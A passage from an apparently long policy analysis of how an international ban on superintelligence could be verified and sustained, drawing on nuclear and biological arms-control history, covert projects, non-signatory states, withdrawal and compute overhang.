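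One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks that neither the United States nor China would even try to cheat on a ban, because both would be afraid of superintelligence. Another replies that fear would only make them agree on a lower limit. Each would still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding that limit, and a government could choose to do so without wanting superintelligence. The first commenter answers that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them.

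The reply about a lower ceiling is persuasive for small violations, because a government could believe that slightly better AI was safe. It is less persuasive for a project aimed at superintelligence, because a leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would gain nothing from building it first. The danger comes from leaders who never shared that fear, or who lose it after several years without incident.

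Private groups might attempt covert projects too. A commenter on the MIRI author's post suggests that a Latin American drug cartel with plenty of money and an interest in unusual weapons could recruit AI researchers and collect chips that a ban had made useless. The author replies that chips would keep their value because people could still lawfully run existing models on them, that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people have the skills a cartel would need, but still calls the problem non-trivial. Covert state projects are the more serious case because a government could protect its project in ways a cartel could not.

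### How methods of detection combine

A covert project has to evade every method of detection to stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four methods (tracking chips, watching power use, monitoring researchers and ordinary espionage) and that each has a 50% chance of exposing a project during its lifetime. If the methods are independent, the project has a 0.5^4, or about 6%, chance of escaping all four, but if a project that evades one always evades the others, the chance is 50%.

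The four detection methods are probably not fully independent, because a government can weaken several at once. A capable security service might intimidate staff, falsify records and keep inspectors away from a site. Suppose one project in five has this kind of protection, which cuts each method's chance of exposing it to 10%, while each method has a 60% chance of exposing any other project. Each method still exposes half of all projects on average, as before, but now about 15% of projects escape all four. About six in seven of those are well protected.

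Governments that expect inspectors to catch them are less likely to start a covert project, so the projects that exist will tend to be well protected. Inspectors who tested their methods on average facilities would therefore overestimate their chances of detecting a real one. Deterrence would still have reduced the total number of projects.

The longer a covert project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they had a 20% chance of finding it in any year, a four-year training run on 10,000 chips would have a 41% chance of escaping notice, and a 29-day run on 500,000 chips would have a 98% chance. These figures ignore that more chips are easier to spot, and that a real project would need far longer than 29 days to prepare and experiment. Even so, leaked chips help a covert project partly by shortening the time it must stay hidden.

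Employees are another danger to the project. If each of 300 employees had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. That calculation also assumes that employees act independently, and governments have kept large weapons programmes secret for years. A commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that espionage would have more than a 70% chance of uncovering a covert project after a shutdown. That figure is untested, and even if it is right, espionage would miss up to three in ten projects, which other methods would have to find.

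More methods also produce more false alarms. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out that a single detection is enough to deter cheating only if an alarm means that someone has cheated. Suppose that inspectors check 1,000 sites, one of which hides a covert project. Their test flags a site 90% of the time if it hides a project and 2% of the time if it doesn't. They should expect about 20 false alarms, and each alarm has only about a 4% chance of being real. The coalition could not bomb a data centre on that evidence. It would have to investigate, which would give a real project more time, and repeated false accusations could weaken the agreement.

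### A supervised shadow project

As a ban went on, inspectors would know less and less about what a hidden team might have achieved. Some people who responded to MIRI's proposal objected that halting frontier research would leave the authorities "flying blind". One remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project, in which an international body would give researchers only as many chips as it thought a covert project had and see how far they got. If they made little progress, the coalition might safely relax some inspections. If they progressed quickly, it would know to look harder for hidden chips or lower its limits.

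The MIRI author sometimes sees the shadow project as ordinary security testing, like a company hiring people to break into its own systems, and sometimes as a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". To learn whether a covert project could build something uncontrollable, the shadow project might have to come close to building it. If international supervision could make that safe, the author argues, the world could allow supervised development and would not need the ban. The author thinks supervised development would be safer than the current race but would still carry an unacceptable risk of losing control.

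Inspectors could learn from a shadow project even if it stopped well before superintelligence. For example, they could see how quickly a small team can improve its algorithms. But those improvements would help a covert project if anyone leaked or stole them. The authorities would also have to decide how many chips to give the researchers, and MIRI's guess ranges from 10,000 to 500,000. With too few chips, the shadow project would give false reassurance, and with too many it might create a danger that no covert project could have. The author takes no firm position on whether to run one and would leave the decision to the agreement's negotiators.

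## How much undetected cheating arms-control treaties accept

Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would miss some chips, and governments would have to decide how many missed chips they could tolerate. Arms-control negotiators have faced similar decisions for decades. Even when a treaty bans a weapon completely, nobody can search every building in a large country, so the parties need a standard for how good detection has to be.

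### Adequate and effective verification

American officials in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained the idea when the Senate was considering SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had to be able to spot cheating large enough to threaten its security, and early enough to respond, but it did not have to spot smaller violations.

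Critics thought this allowed too much cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejects the assumption that secret violations bring too little advantage to matter, and argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which it presented as stricter.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined the new term at the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. He said it meant that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect the violation in time to respond and deny the cheater any benefit (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). This is close to Brown's test, which also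 depends on the scale of the cheating and the time left to react. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to notice patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) still describes the American standard in nearly the same terms as Nitze.

Officials openly accepted that some cheating would go undetected. Nitze told senators that no verification regime could rule out hidden Soviet missiles, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and it would grow less reliable because the Soviets could not flight-test it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that former CIA director William Colby conceded that the Soviets might hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force.

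The Soviet Union had failed to declare 72 SS-23 missiles. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its share. The Soviets had destroyed 239 other SS-23s, so the undeclared ones made up about 23% of that type, but less than 4% of all Soviet missiles known to fall under the treaty's limits. Moscow said it had transferred them to its allies before the treaty took effect. American officials called this a probable violation and accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith. They still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security and declined to delay the next arms treaty over the missiles.

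Woolf points out that deciding which violations are significant is a political judgment. The Heritage Foundation counts missile-tracking radar among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister agrees that the radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke a treaty but thinks it was no use for shooting down American missiles.

Governments can also set the verification standard high to avoid an agreement they dislike. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cites the chief American negotiator of the first SALT talks, who wrote that President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would refuse. A government that opposed a ban on superintelligence could likewise demand more certainty than any inspectorate can offer.

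### How the IAEA sets its goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not making them. Its inspectors need more exact standards than "militarily significant" and "in time", so the agency has set numbers for both.

It begins with the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a period based roughly on that conversion time. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA gives these goals for states where it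 has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

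For the most dangerous materials, the deadline for detection only loosely matches the time needed to make bomb parts. A well-prepared state that diverted plutonium metal could have the parts ready in ten days, about three weeks before the deadline.

Finally, the agency decides how likely inspectors should be to notice that a significant quantity is missing. The 2001 edition gives two levels, 20% and 90%, and the 2022 edition adds one of 50%. A higher probability requires more checks. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with a kilogram of plutonium, and someone has replaced the plutonium in eight of them. Inspectors who pick cans at random must test 6 to have at least a 20% chance of including one of those eight, 17 for a 50% chance and 50 for a 90% chance.

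These percentages are goals for designing inspections, and nobody has measured how often inspectors catch real diversions. According to the 2022 glossary, the probability achieved may be lower than the one chosen, because it also depends on the instruments. If the test in the example recognised a substitute only half the time, checking 50 cans would expose the theft about 66% of the time, rather than 90%. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the advisers who proposed the original figures in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements.

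Sampling also works only on material that inspectors know about. A random check of 200 cans cannot reveal a secret factory in another province.

### Three programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans biological weapons. The Soviets then expanded their own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed tainted meat. The convention had no inspectorate and provided for no routine inspections. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme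 in 1992.

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its main research centre at Tuwaitha. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the government began to enrich uranium in secret, eventually employing thousands of people at several sites, including buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. In 1990 it also started a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, hoping to finish before anyone checked. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War ended the work before the country had enough material for a bomb. The UN Security Council then imposed much tougher inspections, and the inspectors uncovered the programme with help from a defector. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that ordinary safeguards had "largely missed" it.

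Syria, also a member of the treaty, began building a reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001. American officials later said that North Korea had helped and that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation. The builders disguised its shape and left out the usual cooling towers. Israeli intelligence identified it, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, before it started operating. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after the bombing, and in 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

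### What the known cases cannot settle

Defectors, a lost war and foreign intelligence exposed these programmes, and routine inspection uncovered none of them. That is a reason to give a ban strong protection for whistleblowers and access to members' intelligence. Routine inspection may still have pushed cheats into costlier and slower methods, and may have deterred other states altogether, though the IAEA calls that deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable". IAEA inspectors have also had successes, such as finding discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992.

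The three cases also don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many programmes existed in total. We would expect about three discoveries if there had been three programmes and detectors caught 90% of them, or if there had been ten and detectors caught 30%. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, judges half a century of arms-control verification successful "with a few notable exceptions", but those exceptions can include only failures that were discovered.

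The historical record probably misses small and abandoned nuclear weapons programmes more often than completed arsenals. A state that finishes a weapon often has a reason to reveal it, because a secret bomb deters nobody, while a state that gives up has good reason to keep quiet about it. The absence of surprise arsenals is therefore some evidence that few secret programmes have succeeded, but weaker evidence about how many states have tried.

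The known cases show the minimum that a government can hide and for how long. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling case for anyone relying on leaks. If it employed 30,000 people on average between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection, they did more than 400,000 person-years of work before one of them gave Western governments decisive evidence. At that rate, a covert AI project with 300 staff would have less than a 1% chance of a comparable leak in ten years. A single case can't establish the true rate, and few modern states restrict travel and speech as tightly as the Soviet Union did. Still, the assumed 0.5% annual chance of each employee independently exposing a project looks far too high for a police state.

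### The standard for superintelligence

The nuclear standards tolerate small violations because one hidden weapon rarely makes a decisive difference. In 1990 the United States had thousands of warheads, and 72 undeclared missiles did not change what it could do to the Soviet Union. Advocates of a ban believe superintelligence is different. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that it threatens people everywhere, no matter who builds it or where.

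On that view, Nitze's test still applies, but a single system is now enough to be a significant violation. Inspectors have to find a covert project early enough for governments to confirm the finding and stop the work before it succeeds. Israel reportedly obtained photographs of the Syrian reactor in March 2007 and attacked six months later. A coalition that needed as much time would have to discover a covert AI project at least six months before the project succeeded.

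The more often states try to cheat, the higher the detection rate inspectors need. Suppose there is a 50% chance that over 30 years some member starts a project that would end in catastrophe if nobody stopped it. If the coalition chose to accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe from such a project, it would need at least a 98% chance of catching it in time. At 90%, the IAEA's highest level, the risk would be 5%. If five members independently made such attempts, a 90% chance of catching each one would leave a 41% risk, and getting the risk under 1% would take a detection rate of about 99.8%.

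These requirements fall if attempts are rare. With a 5% chance of one attempt, an 80% detection rate would be enough. Leaders' fear of superintelligence might keep attempts rare, but the Soviet Union mass-produced smallpox even though it could have spread back to its own population. Suspicion of the other side helped to justify the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. But smallpox is a weaker deterrent than extinction, and Soviet leaders could at least vaccinate people against it.

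A ban also lacks a reliable significant quantity. With limits as low as those in MIRI's draft, inspectors could miss many small clusters without missing a project large enough to succeed. This safety margin is an advantage, but algorithmic progress can shrink it, whereas physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Suppose superintelligence would take 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a project would need only about 410 after five years, and after eight it could fit inside an unmonitored 16-chip cluster. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 20% a year, the project would still need about 40,000 after five years. The detection standard therefore depends heavily on whether the research restrictions work, and Scher calls verifying them one of the plan's weak points.

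No past treaty has proved able to meet a standard of 98% or more. The Biological Weapons Convention clearly failed to meet it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better, because Iraq and Syria both lost their programmes before they had a bomb, but a war over Kuwait stopped Iraq's and an air strike by a non-member stopped Syria's. The INF Treaty's inspections were unusually thorough but still missed the SS-23s. They ended in 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were gone, which left the treaty "vulnerable to violation", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). After 2010 American officials learned that Russia was developing a forbidden cruise missile. A ban on superintelligence might need inspections for much longer than the INF Treaty had them.

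A ban on superintelligence would also start with less proven verification tools. Harack judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

Nuclear inspectors have improved largely by learning from their failures. After Iraq, the IAEA spent several years designing the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, which Syria had not done. The parties to a ban on superintelligence might not get the chance to learn from a comparable failure, so they would have to find weaknesses in their inspections beforehand, through exercises in which one team hides chips and another looks for them. To be 95% confident of a 98% detection rate, the inspectors would have to find about 150 independent mock projects in a row, and this would show only that they could find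 projects hidden no better than the mock ones.

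## Non-signatory states, withdrawal and collapse

Inspections protect against states that cheat in secret, but they can't stop a state that never joins the ban, or leaves it, from openly working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept this and rely on export controls and sanctions against open defiance, with force as a last resort. In a separate post, MIRI's governance team explains how the coalition would handle states outside it and admits that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk.

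### How outsiders add to the risk

A non-signatory state could build superintelligence itself, but it could also do harm without trying to build it. Companies in member states could move forbidden research there, out of inspectors' reach. Researchers could emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would help a foreign project a great deal. Local scientists could improve chips and algorithms, so a covert project anywhere would need less hardware.

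Outsiders also make membership less attractive. Members have to pay to monitor them, and each member's share is largest at the start, when there are few members. Companies not bound by the rules can undercut those that are, so firms in undecided countries have a reason to lobby against joining. MIRI would respond by giving members access to the coalition's data centres and banning imports of AI services from non-signatory states.

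The worst case is a chain reaction that starts with one state outside the agreement. If that state thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it, it may try. Members would probably try to sabotage the project, but those that doubted the sabotage would work, and still had chips of their own, might leave the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves. The ban could then collapse even if the first state's project failed.

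Criminal groups could use the same gaps. One of MIRI's readers imagined a drug cartel hiring AI researchers. The cartel would have less to fear in a country with no inspectors and a government it could bribe. It would still struggle to get enough computing power, because inspectors would check what remote customers were running on the coalition's chips. It would be harder to stop the cartel from recruiting researchers, since a ban would put many of them out of work. MIRI proposes paying former developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire.

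### Denying outsiders the chips

MIRI's main reply is that an outsider without chips can do little. The coalition would refuse to sell non-signatory states AI chips or the machines for making them. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply chain, which is unusually narrow. MIRI points out that TSMC makes almost all AI processors in only a couple of plants, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory these processors need. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

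This argument fails if China doesn't join the ban. Chinese companies are trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain. MIRI describes their progress as slow, but a ban might have to last for decades. Export controls could delay China but probably couldn't keep it short of chips for that long. They would work much better against a country with no chip industry.

The coalition also needs the countries that supply the AI industry. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the supply chain. Astral Codex Ten expects little trouble from the suppliers, because the companies that matter are in the US, China or client states "kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*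 that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. Those countries probably depend too much on American protection or trade to refuse outright, but ASML's monopoly would let the Dutch government ask for a lot, and each exemption would weaken the controls.

Many chips are already in third countries. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, puts the US share of AI computing power before Plan A's deal at 80%, China's at 8% and all other countries' at 12%. If a ban began when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, those other countries would hold 2.4 million, nearly five times the most that MIRI expects inspectors to miss. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with large stocks of chips join the ban, and expects their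 dependence on trade with the US or China to persuade them.

Better algorithms could make up for missing chips. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. Suppose superintelligence needs a million H100-equivalents and an outsider has 10,000. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, as it has historically, the outsider would have enough after about four years. If algorithmic efficiency instead improved by 20% a year, it would take about 25 years. The historical rate came from a worldwide industry with far more researchers and chips than any outsider would have, so MIRI's "many years" is reasonable as long as researchers in member states don't help.

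The draft tries to prevent such help by having member states make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach, supervise or equip forbidden research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue such research would risk arrest. Governments would also discourage AI researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the US government already does for staff at some scientific offices.

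### How much time a partial ban buys

Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the US alone to delay superintelligence by about six months. They expect a longer delay from an agreement between the US and China without global enforcement, but think the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". They cite a 2025 comparison of different countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems.

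The Forethought critique, published after *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, still describes China as well behind the US in computing power and the ability to advance the best algorithms. That is consistent with a gap of six months or more, but the critique doesn't give the gap in months. If both estimates are roughly right, Chinese companies have stayed within six months of the frontier with about a tenth of American computing power. This suggests that following the frontier takes much less computing power than leading it. Once Chinese companies passed a paused American industry, they would have to develop new methods themselves, and their progress would probably slow. It might slow even earlier if they had been learning from American models.

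Both figures measure how long others would take to reach the point where the leaders stopped, not how long until superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far superintelligence lies beyond that point. If a third country needed two years to catch up and another eight to build superintelligence, a US-China deal that ignored it would keep the risk from that country low for only a decade. For a ban meant to last decades, the couple of years others need to catch up are useful mainly as time to bring the remaining countries in.

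### Whether frightened leaders would stay out

Some ban advocates think few countries would want to stay out. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any government that understood the danger would join the ban and help enforce it, because its leaders would not want to die. It claims that people who expect defiance are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It accepts that such a leader might gamble, but maintains that the evidence shows building superintelligence with current methods would simply be suicide.

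A leader who consulted experts might well conclude that the risk was low enough to take, since most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey that MIRI cites put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. The argument therefore holds only if governments are considerably more worried than the typical AI researcher was. A frightening accident could make them that worried, but it would have to do so in every country with the means to build superintelligence.

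A second argument on the website is that if the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed would probably not test them. This argument requires only the coalition to fear superintelligence. The threat works best against weak states and poorly against a state with nuclear weapons.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

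MIRI wants at least as many countries to join its agreement as have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and includes nearly every state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them, though it neither confirms nor denies this. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested its first weapon in 2006.

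Advocates can point out that such cases are few. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some states outside the treaty also changed their minds. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. If Anyone Builds It counts eighty years without a large nuclear war as a success and says that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

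The treaty's record is much less reassuring for a ban that could fail if even one state built superintelligence. Since 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons while outside the treaty, about one state every 14 years. If states built superintelligence despite a ban at the same rate, there would be an 88% chance of at least one doing so within 30 years. The rate could be much lower, because uranium is common and Pakistan enriched it with 1970s technology, whereas only one company can make the machines needed to produce the best AI chips. It could be higher if governments expected to gain more from superintelligence than from a bomb.

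North Korea illustrates the limits of punishment. MIRI cites the heavy sanctions against North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that defies its rules, but the country kept its nuclear weapons. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that North Korea has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. They showed that restraint after building the bomb. If nobody can control a superintelligence, there is no safe period after building one, so a ban has to prevent countries from building it at all.

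India's case suggests that a coalition might not keep its penalties in place. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed a group to tighten their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India from its restrictions, even though India still had not joined the treaty, largely because the United States wanted closer ties with India. A coalition against superintelligence might make a similar exception for a useful ally.

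Pakistan, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is an example of how an outsider can help members cheat. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's programme. His network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, all of which belonged to the treaty when the dealings began. An AI algorithm would be easier to pass on than centrifuges, which are bulky and difficult to make, because it can be sent by email.

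### Withdrawal and breakout time

North Korea's exit also exposed a weakness in the treaty's rules. Members can leave with three months' notice. North Korea had given notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, so in 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

The MIRI draft is stricter. A departing state would have to spend 12 months helping the coalition neutralise its own large clusters of AI chips and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. If it worked towards superintelligence after leaving, the coalition could still take action against it. MIRI wants these rules because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, so a state that leaves would be more dangerous than most that never joined.

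A small country would find it hard to refuse the ban, but the United States or China could expel the inspectors on the first day and keep its chips. The coalition would then have lost one of its two leaders. The key factor would be the breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it stops complying.

Breakout could be quick, because the draft leaves existing chips running in monitored buildings. Suppose again that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, divided as Forethought describes. China's 1.6 million could complete a training run at the 2025 frontier of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine days, and America's 16 million could complete one in 22 hours. A state that broke out would therefore pass the agreement's training limits almost immediately, though superintelligence might still take months or years of further research. The other members would have to decide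 what to do without knowing how close that state was to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. They write that if the coalition decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others much longer to intervene. Their proposal keeps the chips because people benefit from existing AI and because governments would find such an agreement easier to accept. They are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state anyway. That optimism is reasonable for a small state, but enforcing the rules against a nuclear-armed one might mean a major war.

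### How likely an agreement is to collapse

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI 2040 team, cites a colleague's estimate that the team's own deal, an international slowdown, has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within its first ten years. Friedman gives the team's figure as roughly 48%, presumably the same estimate before rounding.

A 50% risk over ten years is equivalent to 6.7% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have one chance in eight of lasting 30 years without serious damage. The 50% figure is not the chance of an AI catastrophe, because it includes agreements that survive in a weaker form, and because a race that followed a breakdown might end well or give way to a new agreement.

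Astral Codex Ten supports the team's pessimism with two precedents. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Other agreements have lasted longer. The 1972 treaty restricting missile defences survived for 30 years before the United States left, the INF Treaty lasted 31, and North Korea remains the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the annual risk of failure were 6.7%, few agreements should last 30 years.

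But several of these treaties were violated long before they ended. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar in breach of the missile-defence treaty and failed to declare some of its SS-23 missiles under the INF Treaty. The 50% estimate looks reasonable if such violations count as significant degradation, but high if only outright collapse counts.

Verification alone can't make an agreement last. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. A ban would have to survive about seven American presidential elections in 30 years, and each new president could decide that the danger had passed.

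A ban could also be harder to sustain than the slowdown that the estimate describes. Members of Plan A get rapid economic growth and better AI every few years, while members of a ban would give up those benefits for safety they cannot see. But they would also have less to gain from suddenly breaking the agreement, because they would start much further back than a state that broke Plan A in the late 2030s, which would already have vast data centres and AI at the level of top human experts.

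### Compute overhang

The harm from a collapse depends partly on how much computing power people have built up by then. Forethought estimates this effect for Plan A, which holds back software improvements from about 2030 while data centres keep growing. Total computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) about five times faster. Forethought uses this estimate to calculate that an explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

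Unused algorithms add to the overhang. Under Plan A, companies publish their research and regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use, so a state that defected could use all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this.

Plan A is designed so that a defector would lose its data centres. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending encrypted permission. If the deal broke down, both sides would fall back on smaller reserves of chips, in roughly the same proportion to each other as before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that owners would probably destroy their exposed data centres before a rival could seize them, so nobody would need to bomb them.

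Forethought doubts that the threatened side would destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China responded this way, China would lose its own data centres as well, along with factories and robots that by then would make up much of its economy. Its computing power would also fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the reserves reflect the old American lead. Chinese leaders might prefer to join the race unless they were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be disastrous for everyone. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a state to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm.

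A ban would create a smaller overhang. The MIRI draft restricts research, so a defector would have fewer dangerous algorithms to use, and companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips. But the draft still lets factories make AI chips if inspectors track the chips. If demand for existing AI systems kept growing, so would the stock of chips that states could use for training after the ban collapsed.

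The harm from an overhang depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Forethought observes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster can hardly make it worse. If the risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, an overhang could make matters much worse. The people most worried about superintelligence, who include most advocates of a ban, therefore have the least to lose if an agreement fails.

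### A slowdown or a shutdown

*AI 2040* considers a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but recommends the slowdown. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi summarises the team's reasons: governments would be hard to persuade, and the agreement would be unstable once made. If a deal has an even chance of serious trouble within ten years, the team would rather use that time to build AI that can help with safety research than hope the deal lasts fifty years.

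*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% under a simple ten-year slowdown with strict limits on computing power and no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures are one person's judgments, and the 95% assumes that events follow the scenario, so it excludes the 50% chance that the deal breaks down or degrades. The comparison still helps explain the preference for Plan A over a simple slowdown, since the author thinks that what researchers do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Safety work on today's models might be of little use for later ones built on different principles.

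Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees about what the extra research would achieve. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he expects people working on safety with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and push ahead regardless. He thinks that Plan S "has a shot" and that the best result of Plan A would be evidence frightening enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that the team regards Plan S as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

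The disagreement is only partly about how long a shutdown would last. Both sides could accept that a shutdown has a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years and still disagree about whether to attempt one. Someone who thinks ten years of AI-assisted research would probably make superintelligence safe should prefer the research. A shutdown is the better choice for someone who thinks the research would almost certainly fail, because Plan A ends with people building superintelligence anyway.

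### Limiting the supply of chips

Several critics of *AI 2040* think that restricting hardware could make a deal's failure less dangerous. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. This keeps more options open, because adding computing power later is easier than destroying valuable data centres that turn out to be dangerous, but software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. In the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, a contributor to *AI 2040* favours a similar plan that heavily restricts the chip supply, and guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

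A ban could adopt the hardware limits in Forethought's plan, even though that plan, unlike a ban, would let AI advance. If half the existing chips failed every five years and nobody replaced them, a state that broke away after ten years would have a quarter of the computing power it started with. If the stock had doubled every two years instead, the state would have 32 times what it started with, or 128 times as much as in the first case.

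Others would dismantle the chip industry by destroying the chips, the factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers. A state that left the agreement would then have to rebuild an industry that took decades to develop, and it could hardly do so unnoticed. Shutting down advanced chipmaking would also affect phones, cars and scientific computing, and governments would have to compensate some of the world's most valuable companies. A small hidden stock of chips would be worth more once everyone else had none, so dismantling the industry reduces the danger from open withdrawal more clearly than the danger from covert projects.

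### When leaders might give up the ban

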